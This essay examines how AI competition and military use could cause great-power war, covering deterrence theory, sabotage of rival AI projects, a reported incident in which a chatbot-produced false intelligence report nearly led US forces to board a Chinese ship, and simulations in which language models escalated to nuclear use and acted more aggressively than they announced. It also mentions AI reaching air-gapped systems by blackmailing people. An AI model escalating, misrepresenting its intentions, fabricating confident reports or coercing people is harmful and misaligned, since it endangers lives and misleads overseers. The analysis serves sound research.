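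Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war. When *p*₂ is 0.9, war is no longer worthwhile once *c* exceeds 0.4, and the damage from a nuclear exchange could far outweigh the value of most things governments argue about. But *c* measures the cost relative to what is at stake, so the same destruction gives a lower *c* for a government that expects to lose its independence forever than for one arguing about an island. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war.

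### A race that somebody might win

People who fear a war over AI usually expect the winner of a race for superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning so much power that other countries could no longer constrain it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance of such an advantage above 50% if one country develops superintelligence alone. That country might invent extraordinary weapons, remove its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, or outgrow every other economy. If two economies start at the same size and AI makes one grow by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be about three times as large after five years and ten times as large after ten.

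Fearon doubts that even this would amount to domination. He returned to the subject in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that a country that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, even if the attacker has a far larger economy and swarms of AI-controlled drones, and that it can also resist blackmail over its most important interests. He worries more that AI will help terrorists make terrible weapons and help small groups turn societies against themselves.

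There are also doubts about how large a lead could get and how long it could last. Even a very good weapon design has to be bought and manufactured, and Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who expect spies to steal any advantage before it matters much. These objections seem strong against a lead of a few months, but they are weaker if the lead keeps growing because AI is doing the research, since a rival that steals last year's model may not catch up.

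Governments could still go to war over an advantage that was never going to appear. The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Some already talk as if the winner will take everything. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such statements may be meant mainly for domestic voters and legislators, but foreign governments can read them too.

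Rendall and colleagues nonetheless see reasons to doubt that a preventive war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over computer research that looks harmless. They think war would become more likely if a state could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also worsen the existing dispute over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

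Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three ways a preventive war over AGI might start and conclude that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from getting one. Under the model, one possible reason is that a state without AGI would suffer very heavy losses if it attacked the leader, which could retaliate with its full power. A state that already has AGI may believe it can win with few losses, but only until its rival catches up.

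### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A government that feared a rival's AI project could try to damage it without going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state has little reason to try to build superintelligence if it expects its rivals to derail any attempt. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and suggesting how to keep it stable, not calling for attacks.

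*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the threats could escalate. A state might start by launching cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a rival's model, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Ideally, the threat alone would be enough to deter the rival. In Fearon's model, sabotage that kept *p*₂ close to *p*₁ would remove the reason for a preventive war, with much less harm than fighting one.

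If rival states try to deter each other by threatening to attack dangerous AI projects, the standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it, and both are hard. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a training run for a dangerous model may look much like one for a better chatbot, and nobody has agreed on which run would justify an attack. If each of two governments independently had a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that its rival had gone too far, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 64%.

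It is also unclear whether cyberattacks would do enough damage. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which it considers dangerously unstable. Data centres have already become military targets. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. But neither host country has nuclear weapons, whereas a missile strike on American or Chinese soil would risk nuclear retaliation.

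Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend almost the opposite of MAIM, which works only as long as AI projects remain easy to damage. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little, and to avoid an all-out race.

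Which approach is safer depends on how much the first country to reach AGI would gain. Rivals could tolerate a modest lead, and resilience would protect everyone from a hasty attack. But if the first country would gain the power to rule the others, resilience would take away their easiest way to stop it and leave them to choose between a missile attack and submission. MAIM would then have the better case, though false alarms would still be a danger.

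### Could AI find the submarines?

Invading a nuclear-armed state is dangerous because of its second-strike capability, its ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to locate, so several nuclear states hide some of their weapons on submarines or mobile launchers. Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is large, seawater blocks light and radar, and a quiet submarine makes little noise. AI might still find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, more than any human team could study together.

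Suppose a state has six missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the six outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one submarine survives is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. If AI raises the attacker's chance to 95% for each submarine, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 26%. Better detection therefore lowers the chance of survival only slightly at first, but sharply once the attacker is already likely to destroy each submarine.

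These chances of retaliation change the expected cost of war. Suppose retaliation would cost the attacker as much as everything at stake, so that *c* would be 1 if retaliation were certain. With a 98% chance of retaliation, the average cost is 0.98, and no sane government would attack. With a 26% chance, it is 0.26, which is below the 0.4 at which preventive war stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. Leaders may not weigh the possible loss of their cities this way, but a reliable deterrent keeps them from being tempted to attack.

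Assuming that each submarine's risk is independent overstates the defender's chances. The submarines of one navy share a design, a communication system and patrol habits, so a method that finds one may well find them all. Suppose a new method has a 50% chance of finding all six submarines and otherwise finds none. Each submarine still faces a 50% risk, but the chance that at least one survives is only 50%. Navies also keep some of their submarines in port, where they are easy targets. If only two are at sea and each independently faces a 50% risk, the chance that at least one survives is 75%.

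But the calculation also leaves out most of what makes a first strike hard. The attacker has to destroy every submarine, silo, mobile launcher and bomber at nearly the same moment, because the first explosion warns the rest. Fearon stresses that nobody can rehearse this. A state can test an air traffic system every day and fix what goes wrong, whereas a disarming attack has to work the first time against an opponent who is trying to make it fail. Simulations can help, but they rest on assumptions that could be tested only in the war itself.

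The defender can respond too, even without AGI of its own. It can build decoys, add launchers, or choose patrol routes with a physical randomising device, so that no attacker, however intelligent, could predict them without further information. It can also use AI to protect its forces, and Rendall and colleagues accept that AI may make nuclear weapons harder to destroy in some respects.

A missile shield could also threaten deterrence by stopping the warheads that survived a first strike, but it would have to be extraordinarily good. If the strike destroyed 90% of an arsenal of 300 warheads and the shield had a 95% chance of stopping each of the remaining 30, the chance that at least one got through would still be about 79%. Fearon adds that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs across guarded borders, and a state that doubted its missiles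 would get through might hide small nuclear devices in its rival's cities in advance.

Fearon's arguments make a perfect first strike look very unlikely, but they are less reassuring about a crisis. A government can become nervous without being certain that its rival could disarm it, and hiding bombs in foreign cities would be a frightening way to restore the balance. Fearon acknowledges that an arms race to preserve deterrents could bring its own dangers. A state with few submarines might also put its weapons on higher alert or hand more of the launch decision to machines, which would make an error more likely to start a war.

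### Attack and defence in cyberspace

Analysts often say that AI could favour attackers. Fearon's 1995 paper distinguishes three meanings of such an advantage. Attacking might improve a state's chance of winning, cost less than defending, or make results more extreme, so that total victory and total defeat both become more likely. More extreme results can favour peace, since a state that cares most about survival doesn't want to risk total defeat.

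War becomes more likely when striking first improves a state's chance of winning. Suppose war costs each side 5% of the value of what they are disputing. If a state's chance of winning is more than 10 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when its rival does, every peaceful bargain leaves at least one of them better off attacking. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each shoot the other in the back if they could. He doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself, since European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first but had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it makes other causes of war worse by leaving less room for a deal.

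Hacking could create an advantage of this kind. A secret way into a rival's air defences works best as a surprise and stops working once the rival finds and fixes the flaw, so a government in a crisis may feel it must use the flaw before that happens. It also can't show the flaw to its rival to get a better deal, the same problem Japan had in 1904.

AI also helps people to find and repair flaws, and it is unclear which side will benefit more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, use simple models in which greater effort on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, both sides are equally good at finding them, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed:

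| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 99% | About 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 |

If AI eventually finds almost all software flaws, defenders will end up safer than they began, but they first have to get through the period when it has found only some of them. Real defenders are also slower than the ones in the example. Hospitals and power stations run old machines that their operators are afraid to update, and new software brings new flaws. Repairing software also doesn't prevent carelessness, such as the exposed credentials that helped OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.

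The systems that control nuclear weapons are the most dangerous target. Fearon proposes rigorously air-gapping them, or keeping them physically disconnected from other networks. An AI might still reach them by persuading or blackmailing the people inside. Fearon is not sure what anyone could do about an AI with that ability, and he suspects that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

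### How AI might help to keep the peace

Rendall and colleagues list several ways AI might also remove some causes of war. Rapid growth could leave states with less to fight over, and AI advisers might be less prone to the emotions and errors that distort leaders' judgement. AI could also help governments gather information about each other and check whether rivals are keeping arms control agreements.

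The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks the main danger is a long, uncertain period before AGI in which governments misjudge their rivals' progress. A faster and more open race might then be safer than a slow one, because everyone would know sooner how they compared. In the next chapter, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed is the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

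In Fearon's terms, better information can reduce the risk of war from hidden strength, but not from promises that nobody can enforce. For example, it could have stopped Russia from underestimating Japan. But if AI accurately showed two governments that one would dominate the other within two years, the one facing domination would have a clearer reason to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* acknowledges this risk but argues that shared knowledge of AI abilities would probably reduce the chance of war overall.

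A leading state would therefore also have to convince others that it won't abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might do this. It finds the task very hard if rivals are confident that the country will gain a decisive advantage and use it against them, but more manageable if they are unsure, which it considers more realistic. In that case, the United States only has to reassure rivals enough that they don't choose to fight.

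We can use the earlier model to estimate how much reassurance would prevent war. Suppose a declining state thinks its rival will either reach a *p*₂ of 0.9 and exploit it or behave as if the two were still evenly matched. If war costs 0.05, the declining state should attack once it thinks the chance of exploitation is above about 15%. If war costs 0.3, the threshold is about 44%. Reassurance that cut its estimate from 60% to 40% would prevent war in the second case but not the first, so promises of restraint work best between states that already have good reasons not to fight.

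Proposals for making such promises believable are still speculative. Better lie detection could show whether leaders meant what they signed, though they might change their minds later. A developer could build a superintelligence that refused to help its own government subdue other states, but rivals would have to verify this, and the government might be able to retrain the system.

A leading state could also share some of its new strength. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, states that gained territory were sometimes expected to let their rivals gain some too, which Fearon sees as a way to make preventive war less attractive. Sharing can be hard to arrange when it means giving a rival a source of power. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in 1939, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. A state asked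 to share advanced chips or AI models would have the same fear about its rival.

### How often great powers fight, and how bad it gets

No two great powers have fought a major war against each other since 1945, or since 1953 if China counts as a great power when it fought American troops in Korea. Such wars are rare, so estimates of the chance of another depend heavily on the starting year. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events with little or no track record, gives about a 23% chance of one in the next 25 years when applied to the 81 years since 1945. Starting in 1914 and counting both world wars and Korea gives three wars in 112 years. If that rate continued, the chance over 25 years would be about 49%.

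The lower figure makes sense if something has changed since 1945. *The puzzle of war* credits nuclear deterrence and the higher value people now place on life with making large wars between states rarer, though not impossible. But the long peace could also be luck. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that such a quiet period is not unusual even if the underlying risk never changes. He also found that the peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

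Most wars between states are fairly short, and a few cause most of the deaths. Powell cites figures for 78 wars between 1816 and 1985, which lasted about 15 months on average, though 13 lasted three years or more. The First World War killed roughly 1% of the people then alive, and the Second about 3%. Neither would count as a severe risk if "severe" meant ending civilisation, but the first atomic bombs were used only in the last weeks of the Second.

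Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine, because soot from burning cities could block sunlight. Some other scientists expect much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere. Even the estimate of five billion deaths leaves survivors. A war between great powers might end before anyone used a nuclear weapon, so the chance of such a war is not the same as the chance of a severe catastrophe.

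The risk of war between great powers is already high, so AI could do great harm without introducing a new cause of war. If the annual chance of such a war were 1%, the chance of at least one over 25 years would be about 22%. If AI raised the annual chance to 1.5%, the 25-year chance would be about 31%. Nobody has measured how much AI would change the risk, and Kreps and Brundage disagree even about whether a faster race would increase or reduce the danger.

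## How AI in military decisions could cause escalation

A government may start a war because it fears a rival's growing strength, but it can also enter one unintentionally because it believes something false or reacts before anyone has had time to think. In an armed force, sensors send information to analysts, staff recommend a response, a commander approves it, and people or machines carry it out. AI can now help at every stage, and a mistake at any of them could cause escalation, a move to a more dangerous level of conflict.

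### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it.

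The Israeli news site Ynetnews retells CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report, found the mistake and called off the operation.

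The evidence for this is limited. As The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes, CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Not all of them confirmed every detail. In the passage of CNN's story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources describe the boarding party and two describe the aircraft, with one source describing both. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

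CNN's source said that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that the public evidence is not enough to tell whether a clash would have followed. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and killed three people, which caused a serious diplomatic crisis but no war. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) goes further than CNN's source and says that the ship incident could have led to human extinction. Boarding the ship would have been reckless, but extinction would also have required China to fight over it, and then both governments to keep escalating until they used nuclear weapons on a huge scale.

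### How a guess becomes an intelligence report

Armies collect far more satellite pictures, intercepted messages and shipping records than people can read. AI can search all of it, but it will produce many false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear parts, and an AI tool flags 99% of those ships and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 10,000 ships, it will flag about 100 that carry no nuclear parts along with the one that does, so a flagged ship has only about a 1% chance of carrying them. The tool is still very useful, since it leaves people about 100 ships to inspect instead of 10,000, but it becomes dangerous when somebody treats a flag as proof that a ship carries nuclear parts.

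Old data can also mislead an AI tool that otherwise works well. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes a letter in which three Democratic senators cite public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. The strike hit a school in February and killed nearly 200 children and adults, according to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an Azerbaijani news article. CNN had earlier reported that commanders ignored a warning about badly outdated intelligence. If so, the AI was only part of the problem. IANS adds that the senators released nothing that independently confirms either the Minab failure or the one involving the ship. The planners of the Belgrade bombing also had outdated maps, so this kind of error predates AI.

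At the analysis stage, a chatbot can join scattered pieces of information into an explanation that is wrong but sounds as confident as a correct one. A careful analyst who reads it in a chat window knows where it came from and can be suspicious, but the next reader may not know. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) calls this a laundering of authority. Once the analyst had put the chatbot's answer into the standard format, readers had good reason to assume that a professional had checked it. For that reason, the second use of AI may have done more harm than the first. The mistake would have been easy to contain if the report had said that a chatbot had identified the cargo and nobody had confirmed it.

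Agreement among analysts who use AI can also mislead the people who make recommendations. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion article that calls this "synthetic consensus". If the CIA, the State Department and the armed services all rely on the same few models and much the same data, five matching assessments may amount to only one.

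A model can also hide disagreement by combining different views into one number. On 1 May 2011, President Obama's advisers looked at largely the same intelligence but disagreed about how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The article imagines an AI system that turns their views into a probability of 63.7%. That figure looks more precise than anything the advisers said, but Obama would have learned less from it because it leaves out who doubted the evidence and why.

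### What the human checks caught

Commanders who approve an operation are supposed to catch earlier mistakes, but they can do this only if they are willing to doubt what they read. *Spies adopt AI but doubts arise about its reliability* describes studies in which people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, a habit called "cognitive surrender". It also mentions a Princeton study in which an agreeable chatbot gave people false confidence and reinforced what they already believed.

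That could matter in the ship case. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says the United States had gone to war with Iran over a vow to keep it from getting nuclear weapons, so an American analyst might have feared finding nuclear parts. But CNN's account doesn't give the analyst's exact question, so we can only guess that the chatbot was confirming a suspicion.

The analyst didn't confirm the chatbot's identification of the cargo, and the people who received the report began planning an operation without checking the evidence behind it. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The mistake was caught when officials went back to the original material. If a routine procedure prompted them to do so, the military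 has at least one working safeguard, but if they checked only because somebody had doubts, it was lucky.

The incident suggests that keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person has to take part in the decision, may not be enough. People asked the question, sent the report, prepared the operation and stopped it. If a false claim passes through four people who each check the evidence independently and have an 80% chance of catching it, it will get past all four about once in 600 times. But if the last three assume that the first one did the checking, it will get past them one time in five, so adding more people hardly helps if they all trust the person before them.

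The best-known false alarm of the Cold War ended similarly. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he couldn't be sure. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

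Petrov had only minutes to decide, while the American officials could wait until just before the boarding. But Petrov, unlike them, knew the warning came from a machine and knew some of its weaknesses. A chatbot can also give several paragraphs of plausible reasons to believe its claims, while a satellite alarm gives none, so a chatbot's mistakes may be harder to dismiss.

### When both sides automate their responses

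At the last stage, AI can guide drones, choose targets for missile defences or respond to a cyberattack in less time than a person takes to read a message. This speed can save lives, for example when 50 drones attack a ship and an officer doesn't have time to consider each one. But two automated forces may respond to each other before anyone on either side understands what is happening.

Suppose two air forces each have a rule to keep 10% more aircraft ready for combat than the other side. Neither rule is aggressive, and both sides follow their rule without error. One side readies ten aircraft for an exercise, and the other responds. After 30 responses, the last side to move has about 175 aircraft ready. This takes half an hour if software responds once a minute, but more than a week if officers take six hours over each response, which leaves plenty of time for one government to call the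 other.

Real forces have limits and cautious commanders, so the numbers wouldn't grow like this for long. But a government that sees a rival's aircraft suddenly prepare for war may conclude that an attack is coming, especially if it is already worried about its second-strike capability. Even an officer with the power to stop the response may have only seconds to decide, and might just approve the recommendation on the screen.

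Governments may also have a reason to give up control on purpose. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. An opponent can't hope that a machine will lose its nerve, as a president might. Less human control would also make a false alarm much harder to survive, since there might be no one to ignore it as Petrov did.

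### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have also had language models play the leaders in simulated crises. According to Payne, of King's College London, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The models also couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents. Those models are now old, and Payne objects that such studies usually involve a single decision or very simple rewards, so they don't show how reputations develop.

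Payne's own games were much longer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two imaginary nuclear superpowers. One country had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a risk-taking leader. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. Twelve had a deadline, and the other nine could run for up to 40 turns.

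On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 actions, which were described only in words and ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more extreme one. The model whose action was replaced was told it was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result.

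At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack, which would be aimed at the enemy's homeland. The three models behaved quite differently:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
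| Threatened a strategic attack or went further | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached full nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a very small one to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position.

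GPT-5.2's behavior differed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won most of its games. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets" on the 19th, which the accident rule turned into full nuclear war. In his main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars to that rule, though in some footnotes he describes the model as choosing them. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war.

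The opponents' forecasts were wrong when accuracy mattered most. Gemini identified the possibility that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted another empty threat. Claude's small moves usually matched what it had announced, but at the middle levels of escalation, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents didn't adapt, although they had a record of its earlier moves.

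Payne suggests that training on human preferences made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until defeat looked certain, though he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. He also wonders whether models use nuclear weapons so readily because they don't feel the fear that restrained leaders in 1962. He adds that human restraint may be weaker than it looks, since it has been tested for only about 80 years.

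### What such games can show

The prompts encouraged some of the escalation. One scenario told the models that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited that instruction to explain why it had to press its advantage. Payne found that the models reasoned about acting before the balance of power shifted in every game about a rising and a declining state. The models may only have been following a script that pointed toward preventive war, so this result is weaker support for the theory of preventive war than it seems. The models have also learned from a great deal of Cold War strategy, much of it written by people who thought tactical nuclear weapons were usable.

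But prompts don't explain everything. In the same scenario about protecting an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. The difference must have come from the models or from chance.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for the change, even with so few games. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, it would have lost all four games without a deadline only about 3% of the time. But the deadline may not be the whole cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, as Payne acknowledges.

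Nothing was at stake for the players. Claude won more games than either rival while using nuclear weapons in most of them, and no real government would regard that as success. The game had no generals who could refuse an order, no allies who could object, and no way to check whether an accident was really an attack. The Chinese ship incident ended safely because officials could look at the original evidence, which the models couldn't do. No people played Payne's game, so it can't show whether models are more aggressive than human leaders would be under the same rules. The study by Lamparth and colleagues is better for that comparison.

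The games are more useful as a warning about how to test AI advisers. Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but a staff officer in a crisis might well ask one for options. The officer's question would probably mention a deadline, a dangerous rival and the risks of looking weak, as Payne's prompts did. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it very cautious. Payne has published his code and results, so other researchers can test whether newer models behave the same way.

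### The risk of refusing AI

People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending toward them, but the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing. A well-designed AI system might have pointed out the contradiction. Similar tools could warn a planner that a map is ten years old, or search thousands of records for evidence that a suspicious cargo is harmless. The opinion article on "synthetic consensus" recommends designing AI to challenge its users by offering the strongest competing explanation and separating facts from predictions.

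The US military's policy relies more on speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy". The memo announcing it promises to put leading American models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", at every level of secrecy. The strategy includes projects to use AI in managing battles, intelligence and decision-making. In a speech, Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind, because it might one day have to fight China or another adversary that uses AI to keep an advantage.

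Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists deals for SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon to supply the military with AI models. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and the government briefly banned the company.

The officials have a point, because a military that analyzes intelligence slowly could miss a real attack, and one that can't stop a swarm of drones may lose its ships. Faster analysis could also make a crisis safer. If AI cuts the time needed to assess a missile warning from ten minutes to one, the president has nine more minutes to think. But the military might instead plan to retaliate nine minutes sooner, and fear of a rival's speed would encourage it to do so.

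AI may lower the error rate without reducing the number of errors. If analysts write 1,000 reports a month and 2% contain a serious mistake, they produce 20 bad reports. If AI helps them write 10,000 and only 0.5% contain one, they produce 50. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI is already increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. One source said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Another said that the ship was not an isolated case.

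The need for speed is also a weak argument against the missing check. Drones may leave no time for one, but a cargo ship moves slowly, and confirming its cargo before sending armed people to board it would have given China no advantage. Requiring analysts to label conclusions that came from a chatbot would be even less of a burden.

The three senators who wrote about Minab, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, accept that AI has a place in intelligence work, but they complain that the Pentagon's strategy treats rules as obstacles to faster adoption. They have asked inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate the reported failures and any that remain secret. Such an inquiry could answer part of the question by counting the serious errors in reports that analysts wrote with AI and in those they wrote without it.

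## How rivalry causes accidents and accidents cause conflict

Rivalry can make accidents more likely, because a military that fears falling behind may skip a check it would otherwise make. AI developers are under the same pressure. Accidents can also make conflict more likely. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign government's computers by accident, the break-in looks much like an attack by the country the agent came from. Remedies are harder to find because a measure that reduces the danger of accidents may increase the danger of war.

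### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI could lead to disaster. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

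A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility toward the rival. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams are racing, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so the race is worth 0.5 to each. If only one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. If it won, its AI would work 90% of the time, so the race is worth about 0.54 to it. The other team has the same reason to cut. If both cut to 0.9, each again wins half the time, but the race is worth only 0.45 to each.

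The cuts continue until both teams reach a safety level of 0.5. A team that then cut to 0.4 would again win 59.5% of the time, but the race would be worth about 0.24 to it, slightly less than the 0.25 it gets by staying at 0.5. Neither team can do better by changing only its own safety level, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team expects half of what it would have had if both had stayed completely safe. Warning the teams about the danger wouldn't help, because both already understood it.

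### More teams, less hostility, more information

In the version where nobody knows any team's capability, the safety level for *n* teams is µ / (*en*), but never more than 1. Safety falls as teams are added because each team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own lack of precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With µ still at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

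| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility always makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. If the relative importance of capability (µ) is 5 and hostility (*e*) is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners on safety in this case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

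In the model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. When everyone's capability is known, the leader always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

For example, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the second team doesn't try. If the leader chose any higher safety level, the second team would have a reason to take the risk of overtaking it.

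In the race model, better information about rivals makes an accident more likely. This complicates Sarah Kreps's case for an open race, which is that governments would be less likely to misjudge one another. Better information can still prevent some wars.

### Which assumptions matter

Nobody can measure µ or *e*, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model can show which changes would help, but some of its conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions.

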